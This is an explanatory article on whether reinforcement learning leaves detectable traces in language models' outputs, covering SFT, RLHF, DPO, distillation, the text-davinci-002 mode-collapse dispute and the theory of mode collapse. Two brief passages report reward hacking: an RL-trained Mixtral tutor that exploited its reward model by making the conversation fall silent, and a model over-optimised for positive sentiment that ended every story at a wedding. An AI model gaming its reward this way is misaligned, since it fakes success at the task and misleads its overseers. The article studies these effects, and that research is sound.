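# Behavioural fingerprints of reinforcement learning in language models

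## Imitation, reward training and the models that mix them

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a kind of imitation, the developers supply example answers and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

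Researchers have reported that after RL, a model's answers to the same question vary less, its confidence matches its accuracy less closely, its replies become long and heavily formatted, and it gains less from repeated attempts than the base model does. If these changes were reliable signs of RL, outsiders could use a model's answers to learn about its training, which is otherwise hard to do. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that as of November 2024, none of the top fifty models on ChatBotArena, a public ranking, had released its post-training data.

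Can someone who has only a model's answers tell that a reward shaped them? This question has to be more precise before any evidence can help answer it, because most current models have been trained by both imitation and reward, and several common methods do not fit cleanly into either category.

### Two objectives for one distribution

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

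π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and training moves probability from some answers to others. The variety and length of the answers, and the success rate over many attempts, are properties of this distribution.

SFT starts from a set of prompts with given answers. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as

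L_SFT = −E [ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ],

where the average E runs over the example answers. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the examples surprise the model. Base models train on the same loss, applied to ordinary text. As Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF Deciphered*, minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the training text and that of the model. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A perfect imitator thus reproduces the frequencies in its examples: if 30 per cent of them open with "Certainly", so do 30 per cent of its own answers. Nothing in the loss registers whether an example was any good.

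RL replaces the examples with a reward function r(x,y), which gives each answer a number. The usual objective is

J(π) = E [ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the average now runs over answers that the model itself has sampled. The reference model π_ref is normally the model as it stood before RL began. The second term is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference, and β sets its weight. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what happens without the penalty: the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over several if they tie for first place.

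With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out briefly, takes one rearrangement. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under a single logarithm turns the objective into −β · D_KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*.

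Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 1 the optimal model is correct 23 per cent of the time, at β = 0.25 about 86 per cent, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.9 per cent. The reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

RL can also fail to teach answers that a model rarely produces, because it has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. A finer-grained reward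 that gives partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem. SFT doesn't have the problem because its training examples supply the text.

The closed form describes the end point of training, but real runs may stop well short of it or have a different end point. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose RL stage has no KL penalty, which they call common practice. Strictly, then, the formula does not apply to these models. The unpenalised optimum does not describe the released models either, because the team ran RL on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps, later extended the run to 2,300, and found that performance had still not levelled off.

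### The usual pipeline

Developers mostly apply these methods in sequence. The Tülu 3 recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, has become a common template. Its SFT stage trains on prompts paired with completions, its preference stage on pairs of better and worse answers, and its last stage on prompts whose answers a program can check. Lambert and colleagues named this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

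The preference stage has two versions. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which they prefer, and use those preferences to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, developers use RL to train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

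For a summarisation task in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and they set β to 0.05. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the newer version of the preference stage, trains directly on the comparison pairs and needs no separate reward model.

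Olmo 3 is unusually well documented, and its data show how much imitation comes before RL. Pretraining covers nearly six trillion tokens. Another 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" include instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the base model has been trained on text that resembles a post-trained model's answers. The smaller reasoning model then goes through SFT on about 2.27 million examples, with reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is followed by DPO on 200,000 pairs and finally RL on about 105,000 prompts.

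Scoring in that RL stage differs by subject. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, code has to pass tests, and instruction-following answers have to satisfy every stated constraint. For general chat, another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1, so a stage called RLVR can also include rewards based on judgement. Training samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative weights.

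### Cases that fit neither description

A developer can sample many answers, have people rate them, and fine-tune the model on the top-rated ones. The loss is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the ratings determine which answers the model learns to copy. The best-known dispute over such a case is about OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Kirk and colleagues included it in their comparison, with N = 16, to find out whether the differences between SFT and RLHF come from having a reward model or from the type of optimisation. Selection alone doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer can build its effect into the weights by training a model to imitate the selected answers. If a good answer appears 10 per cent of the time and always wins when it appears, it will win in about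 81 per cent of batches of sixteen. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore give that answer about 81 per cent of the time, without any RL. The Olmo 3 team used a similar method for part of its SFT data. For one set of Python problems, it sampled up to sixteen answers per prompt from QwQ-32B and filtered them for correctness with automatically generated tests.

SFT on filtered samples is even closer to RL when the samples come from the model being trained. The gradient of expected reward is the average of r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing, and each correct answer contributes exactly what it would in SFT. A single step of SFT on freshly sampled, correct answers is therefore, up to a scale factor, a step of the simplest RL algorithm. The methods differ after that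 step because RL draws new samples as the model changes, and current RL algorithms also make wrong answers less likely. Yu and colleagues' survey lists other hybrids, including CHORD, which shifts gradually from an SFT loss to an RL loss, and RIFT, which is classed as fine-tuning but assigns a positive reward to correct reasoning and a negative reward to incorrect reasoning.

DPO sits awkwardly for a different reason. Rafailov and colleagues took the closed-form optimum and solved it for the reward:

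r(x,y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. What remains is a loss on a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The procedure works on a fixed set of texts, as SFT does, and involves no sampling during training. Its target is nevertheless the optimum of the RLHF objective, and the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to preferred ones, which plain imitation never does. It is fair to describe DPO as reward-based in aim and supervised in method.

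Preference data doesn't always come from judging answers. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the team took the preferred answer in each pair from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and nobody judged the pairs. Further SFT on the 32B model's reasoning had made the Olmo model worse, but training on the contrast between the two Qwen models' answers improved it. The implied reward is roughly for resembling the large model more than the small one, which is close to imitation.

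Distillation, meaning SFT on answers from another model (the teacher), can pass on the effects of reward training indirectly. Clay and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1, one of Olmo 3's two SFT teachers, as rewarded in RL only when a long chain of reasoning ended in exactly the right answer. A student that copies R1's text trains on a purely imitative loss and may never receive a reward itself, but reward training shaped the text it copies. Experimental baselines can be affected in the same way. The instruction-following SFT model in Kirk and colleagues' comparison learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and so inherited whatever had shaped those answers.

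In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Each token's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Summed over the tokens in each answer and averaged over the student's answers, the scores equal −D_KL(student ‖ teacher), which is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The student thus learns from its own samples, as in RL, but its goal is to imitate the teacher. Developers now use this method to merge several RL-trained specialists into one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, each trained with a short SFT phase followed by RL, and a final model that learns from both this way. MiMo-V2-Flash, according to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), adds an outcome reward to the teacher's score, so each update combines imitation and reward. *Replay, Don't Resample* itself proposes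 training the merged model on the experts' logged work instead of its own answers, so it learns from fixed examples, as in ordinary distillation.

The Olmo 3 team also trained models by applying RL directly to a base model, under the name RL-Zero. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares them with models that went through SFT first. RL-Zero post-training involves no imitation of given answers, but the base model has already been trained on midtraining data that includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the models are not a pure case of reward training. Ettinger and colleagues released them partly because earlier work of this kind had started from models with undisclosed training data, which left it unclear how much of an apparent effect of RL was already present in the base model.

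Two claims that sound alike come apart across these cases.

| Training of the final model | Was a reward or preference used somewhere? | Did RL update this model? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on people's own writing | No | No |
| SFT on highly rated or best-of-N answers | Yes, to choose the examples | No |
| DPO on judged pairs | Yes, in the labels | No |
| DPO on pairs from a large and a small model | Not in the labels | No |
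| SFT on an RL-trained teacher's answers | Yes, in the teacher's training | No |
| On-policy distillation from RL-trained experts | Yes, in the experts' training | In form, with the teacher as the source of the score |
| RL from a base model | Yes | Yes |

The claim that a reward was used somewhere in the history of a model, or of the text it learned from, is broader than the claim that the model itself was updated by RL, and evidence for the first need not support the second. Since so much SFT data now comes from other models, the broader claim may hold for nearly every recent assistant. The narrower claim is more informative and will usually be harder to establish.

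For any model π, including one trained only by imitation, substituting the reward β log(π/π_ref) into the closed form returns π. Every language model is therefore the exact optimum of RL under some reward, so a distribution alone can never prove that RL took place. It can only make RL more likely, if the reward it implies is one that a developer would plausibly have used (such as correct answers or human raters' preferences) and if imitation would rarely have produced the same distribution.

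### What an outsider can observe

How far such an inference can go depends on access to the model. With black-box access, an outsider can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the weights, the training data or intermediate versions of the model. The most restricted form provides only samples. The outsider can then estimate how frequent an answer is by asking the same question many times, which works for short answers unless they are rare. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a thousand samples. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the outsider has to compare their length, vocabulary, meaning or correctness instead.

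Token probabilities give much more information than sampled text alone, because even one answer then shows the probability the model assigned to each token and to the alternatives. Published work does not always distinguish these two kinds of access. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to detect whether a given problem was part of a model's RL training. They call their setting black-box because the detector can only query the model for outputs. However, their method compares the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, which the text of an answer does not contain.

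The third level adds the matching base model. Most of the proposed marks are comparisons, such as less variety or worse calibration than before, and without the earlier model an outsider has to guess the starting point. With both models and their token probabilities, one can compute log(π/π_base) for any answer and see which answers post-training favoured. This ratio covers all of post-training, so isolating the RL stage requires the version of the model from just before it. The Olmo 3 team published that version, but most developers don't publish theirs. For Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that wrote Olmo 3's preference data, even the base model is unavailable.

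## When a trait counts as evidence that a reward was used

A trait of a model's answers is evidence of RL only if it is more common among RL-trained models than among models that learned purely by imitation. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is:

LR = P(mark | RL) / P(mark | SFT only).

The likelihood ratio for a trait is the share of RL-trained models that show it divided by the share of imitation-trained models that show it. By Bayes' rule, observing the trait in a model multiplies the odds that the model had RL by this ratio. A trait counts as a "fingerprint" only if the ratio is well above 1.

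The following example uses invented numbers. An outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model had RL, and 90 per cent of RL-trained models show a certain trait. If 60 per cent of SFT models also show it, the trait is 1.5 times as common in RL-trained models, and seeing it raises the probability of RL only to 60 per cent. If 5 per cent of SFT models show it, the trait is 18 times as common in RL-trained models, and the probability rises to about 95 per cent. A researcher who examined only RL-trained models could not tell these two cases apart, because 90 per cent of the models would show the trait in both.

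The absence of a trait is also evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of RL models and 40 per cent of SFT models lack the trait. If a model is initially judged 50 per cent likely to have been trained with RL, not finding the trait lowers that probability to 20 per cent, whereas finding it would raise the probability only to 60 per cent.

The starting probability also matters. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes large-scale RL as the centrepiece of post-training by 2025, so one might reasonably start at 95 per cent for a recent commercial assistant. A likelihood ratio of 18 raises that to 99.7 per cent, which makes little practical difference. For a small model from an unknown developer, one might start at 10 per cent. The same ratio raises that to 67 per cent, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it to only 14 per cent.

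Two traits with a likelihood ratio of 3 each raise a 50 per cent probability to 90 per cent if they occur independently within each group of models. If one is a consequence of the other, the second adds no evidence and the probability rises only to 75 per cent. Low variety and a small gain from repeated attempts could easily be related in this way, because a model that keeps giving the same answer gains little from trying again.

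### The text-davinci-002 case

OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF, but in 2022 many people who used the model attributed its repetitive answers to RLHF. The best-known account, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had a title ending in "due to RLHF". Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer.

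The post compares text-davinci-002 with davinci, an OpenAI base model. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied replies, while text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Even when the prompt described a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

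The author also rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue. After one fairly drastic change to the second sentence, the model still wrote exactly the same last sentence. The author called such endings attractors and found none in the base model.

According to OpenAI's index of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF had seemed a natural explanation for the model's extreme confidence, because RL tends to reduce variety, while imitation penalises a model for being more certain than its examples justify. Before publishing the index, OpenAI had mentioned in a blog post that the models it offered to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" method, which used the same human feedback data. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest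 GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and adds that the next version, text-davinci-003, was trained with RL against a reward model.

The author removed RLHF from the title and added a correction at the top telling readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text mentioned RLHF. The observations still held, but RLHF no longer explained them. The author had discussed these behaviours with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned whether RLHF was the cause. People still disagree about who was at fault. In the discussion under the forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one side accuses OpenAI of misleading readers for ten months of 2022, and the other says its documentation was merely easy to misread.

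Diagnosing reinforcement learning from near-deterministic answers assumes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) almost never produces them. One counterexample removes the grounds for that assumption, but it cannot establish a likelihood ratio.

However, FeedME was not pure imitation either. Let R be 1 for an answer rated 7 out of 7 and 0 for any other, and let μ be the distribution of the samples that labellers rated. The expected reward of a model π then satisfies

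J(π) ≥ E_μ [ R · log π ] + constant,

because π/μ is never less than 1 + log(π/μ). The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the top-rated samples, so raising it raises a lower bound on the chance of a top rating. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects SFT and RL through the same kind of reward-weighted objective. But leaving out the bad examples, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), keeps a model closer to μ and limits its progress until someone draws new samples.

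Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitating the samples. The claim that RL had updated text-davinci-002 was false, but human ratings had certainly helped shape its answers.

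### A direct comparison and its critics

Researchers at the same company later compared OpenAI's code-davinci-002 (the base model for the other two), text-davinci-002 (trained with FeedME) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). They used prompts that ended just before a random number and calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 4.6 when 101 numbers are equally likely. OpenAI's interface did not return every token's probability, so the researchers also calculated the highest entropy that the missing probabilities would allow.

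On the original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, including imitations of a Python session and a command line, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other models. The researchers concluded that mode collapse was more characteristic of the SFT model than of the RLHF model. They suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks, might explain this.

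They also re-examined one of the original post's odder examples, a comic story about a lawyer for a Google chatbot. text-davinci-002 had kept cutting the story short by making a character leave. davinci did much the same, with a character leaving in six of ten attempts.

Some of the criticism concerned the baseline. The researchers had first used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that the other two models came from code-davinci-002. When the researchers used the correct baseline, they no longer found any prompt on which the base model had by far the lowest entropy.

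Another commenter objected that next-token entropy misses the kind of sameness that readers notice. The original post included an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model that developers had trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model might have many plausible choices for each word and still end every story the same way. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, the opposite of the researchers' ranking. Comparing whole answers by meaning might have resolved this, but the researchers had already tried it with OpenAI's embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, and had given up because similar answers came out far apart.

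The comparison shows that RLHF need not produce the preference for 97. Four prompts about random numbers are too few to rank the two training methods. The methods also may not have been fully separate, because *GPT is something really wide*, a secondary account of OpenAI's index, describes text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with RL added. If that is right, the comparison measured what RL changed in a model already trained with FeedME.

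Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* scheduled both models for withdrawal on 4 January 2024, and its *All models* now lists two later base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, as shut down too.

A similar question came up more recently about OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model whose written reasoning can be hard to read. According to a commenter under *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo thought an SFT stage was the most likely cause. This is a second-hand report of one person's judgement, but Schoen had seen o3's reasoning at several stages of training, which most outsiders never see.

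### Other explanations that a test must rule out

Temperature is a sampling setting that changes how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with probability p is sampled with probability proportional to p^(1/T), so lower temperatures give less varied text. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, a temperature of 0.3 changes them to 79 and 21 per cent. The researchers generated davinci's lawyer stories at 0.3, so the setting may account for some of their similarity.

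Temperature does not seem to explain text-davinci-002's behaviour, though. In Conjecture's post, raising it to 1.4 had little effect, as the formula predicts, since a token at 99 per cent with a single alternative only falls to 96 per cent. At 1.9 the answers turned into nonsense before they became usefully varied. Changing the temperature also never changes the order in which a model ranks tokens, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed largely unrelated to that of the base models. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities can check for such reordering.

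The format of the prompt can matter just as much. When a prompt looked like a Python session, text-davinci-002 chose random numbers more evenly than davinci did, but this worked much less well when the same code was put inside a chat. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A test that runs the chat model in its template and the base model without one changes two things at once, so it needs to run both models in both formats.

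A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, often hidden from users. An instruction to stay neutral or keep answers short can make replies more uniform without any further training. Testers can avoid some of this problem by using a developer's programming interface, where they can usually control these instructions, instead of a consumer app.

Training data can produce the same effects whether a model learns from examples or from rewards. If labellers write a similar cautious reply to every contentious question, an accurate imitator will give that reply every time. The post's author first suspected this with the bugs question, but doubted that it could explain the lawyer stories, which were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. Developers sometimes want uniform answers. One commenter said that a model that is 80 per cent sure of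 a claim should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80 per cent of its replies. Developers can teach this by example or by reward, so a fair comparison of the two methods has to use the same prompts and human judgements for both.

Distillation from an RL-trained teacher is the hardest of these to rule out, because outsiders usually can't find out where a model's training examples came from.

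### The argument that identification is impossible

A more general objection applies even if a test controls for all of these, because every model is the exact optimum of RL under the reward β log(π/π_ref). Suppose a reference model gives two answers a probability of 50 per cent each, and SFT changes these to 80 and 20 per cent. With β = 1, the implied rewards are 0.47 and −0.92, and RL with those rewards would also lead to 80 and 20 per cent.

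Many other rewards would have the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is true of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, so adding 10 to both rewards makes no difference. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number makes no difference either. So even an outsider who knew that RL had taken place could not recover the scale of the reward, or tell whether answers to one prompt had scored higher overall than answers to another.

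The construction needs both models to have the same support, meaning that neither gives zero probability to an answer that the other could produce. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that an optimum always satisfies this condition. If a model gave zero probability to an answer that the reference allows, moving a tiny probability ε to that answer would change the expected reward in proportion to ε, but it would reduce the KL penalty by about βε log(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small enough. Language models normally give every token some probability, so they meet the condition unless a sampling setting cuts off unlikely tokens.

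In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) added the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. They did this with Llama-2-chat, whose training included RLHF, and with Vicuna, which had only SFT on conversations between users and ChatGPT. The formula treats the log-ratio as a reward in both cases, although only Llama-2-chat was trained with RL.

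The reward is harder to work out from behaviour when an agent acts in an environment where chance affects the results. This is because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows, the exact reward then depends on the value of intermediate situations as well as on the model's probabilities.

Outputs alone can never prove whether a model was itself trained with RL, because someone could fine-tune a base model on a very large number of answers sampled from an RL-trained model. If the imitation were perfect, the two models would have the same output distribution, and every possible observation would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them.

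### Replies to the argument

A suitable reward exists mathematically, but developers do not use arbitrary rewards. The implied reward for an ordinary SFT model could be a huge list of preferences for particular wordings, different for every prompt. Real rewards are usually simple rules that apply to many prompts, and some would leave a recognisable pattern. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, then at the optimum log(π/π_ref) is higher for correct answers by exactly 1/β. With β = 0.25 the gap is 4 on every prompt, a regularity that imitation of human writing would be unlikely to produce.

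Even if an outsider had enough access to measure this gap, a clear result would leave some doubt about the training method, because SFT on answers selected for correctness can also make a model favour correct answers fairly consistently.

Even a simple reward may be hard to recognise from the behaviour it produces. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) used RL with a KL penalty to train Mixtral to play a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. The trained model exploited the reward model by having both sides fall silent. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and continuing the silence added little. The overall KL divergence from an imitator can therefore be small even when RL has changed a conversation completely. Few people would guess from the silence that the reward was for positive sentiment.

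Training usually stops before the optimum. A commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* observed that developers optimise models only a small amount. A well-tuned RL algorithm can then do without an explicit KL penalty, because it already limits how quickly the model changes. Developers therefore release an intermediate model, and two methods with the same optimum may produce quite different intermediate models.

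*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why the strongest fine-tuning results come from training a reward model and sampling from the language model, even though the first can only lose information from the original data and the second cannot add any. The stronger results make it plausible that SFT and RL leave different traces in practice, but only experiments can show what those traces are. Stopping training early would also blur the constant gap of 1/β.

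An outsider does not need proof that a reward was used. According to the impossibility argument, every RL history has an SFT history that matches it perfectly, but a likelihood ratio depends on how common such matches are among real models. In another invented example, a mark appears in 90 per cent of RL models, in 90 per cent of SFT models that copied an RL-trained teacher, and in 5 per cent of SFT models trained on human writing. If the prior probability of RL is 50 per cent, the probability that a model with the mark had RL itself is as follows.

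| Share of SFT models that copied an RL-trained teacher | Likelihood ratio | Probability of RL after seeing the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

Developers change how they train models, so the same trait can be good evidence in one period and nearly worthless in another. One such change is the move to on-policy distillation from several teachers, which Lambert and Timbers date to 2026.

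## Why maximising a reward narrows a model's outputs

For RL with a KL penalty, the closed-form optimum gives the exact effect of a reward on a model's choice between two answers, a and b. Writing the formula once for each answer and dividing one by the other cancels Z(x), which leaves the odds rule:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

The new odds are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

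Suppose the reference model gives *a* five times for every three times it gives *b*. If both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 5:3 whatever β is. If *a* earns 0.2 more, the odds become about 2.5:1 at β = 0.5 and about 12:1 at β = 0.1. If *b* earns the extra 0.2 instead, *a* is still slightly more likely at β = 0.5, but the odds favour *b* by about 4.4:1 at β = 0.1. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.39.

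### Small reward gaps and weak penalties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this rule to argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in common RL settings, even perfect training with unlimited data would produce a model with a narrow range of outputs, because the optimum itself is narrow. If two answers were equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 more, it becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value.

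RLHF is especially prone to this effect, because a learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers are one point apart, people prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time. A model that imitated the winners of many such comparisons would give the better answer at the same rate. RL on a reward model fitted to those comparisons instead multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of that answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, the factor is about 485 million if the reward keeps its original scale. Real runs may stop long before that point, but training still moves the model towards giving the better answer almost every time, even though people prefer it in only 73 per cent of comparisons.

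Verifiable rewards usually give every correct answer the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a rare correct answer then never becomes more likely relative to a common one, and that lowering β doesn't help. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer 9 per cent of the time, another 1 per cent, and wrong answers otherwise. At a very low β, the optimal policy gives the two correct answers about 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Both are about ten times as likely as before, and their ratio is still nine to one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But the reference model already had this imbalance, so it is not a trace of RL.

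In their own experiment, the outputs narrowed more than the odds rule predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have caused the collapse. Any run that settled on 2 certainly missed the optimum, which would still have favoured 1.

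### The direction of the penalty

The usual penalty, the reverse KL D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers, so it heavily penalises the trained model for dropping an answer that the reference model often gives. Many researchers have therefore expected reverse KL to concentrate the model on a few answers and forward KL to preserve variety.

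According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition comes from fitting a very simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match such a target under either divergence. Changing the penalty in RL also changes the target itself, to

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, under common settings, both penalties tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

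The formulas support this for the favourite answer, but they differ greatly for the runner-up. The following odds are for the earlier example, where *a* is 0.2 ahead and no other answers are possible.

| β | Odds of a over b, reverse KL | Odds of a over b, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5:1 | 2.4:1 |
| 0.1 | 12:1 | 6.3:1 |
| 0.01 | about 800 million:1 | 54:1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁸⁷:1 | about 530:1 |

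At β = 0.01, a sample of a thousand answers would include b about 18 times under the forward penalty and almost certainly never under the reverse penalty.

### How equally good answers drift apart

Collapse among tied answers needs a different explanation, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find one in the way training proceeds. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward exactly, with no penalty. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. If outcomes i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages Aᵢ and Aⱼ, then

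d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

A model samples common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. This multiplies each answer's advantage by the probability the model gives it. If two answers are equally good, the more likely one therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50 per cent of the time, another correct answer 30 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their terms in the equation are 0.10 and 0.06, so the gap between the two answers widens. Solving the equation shows that the odds between them rise from 5:3 to about 3.8:1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, and to about 9.5:1 when it reaches 0.1 per cent. The KL-penalised optimum for the same rewards keeps the odds at 5:3.

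Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially. With pass-or-fail rewards it grows more slowly, because a correct answer's advantage equals the share of answers that are still wrong, which shrinks as the model improves. Once the model is nearly always right, training does little more to separate the probabilities of its correct answers. Real runs also use finite samples, so chance can break an exact tie that the equation would preserve.

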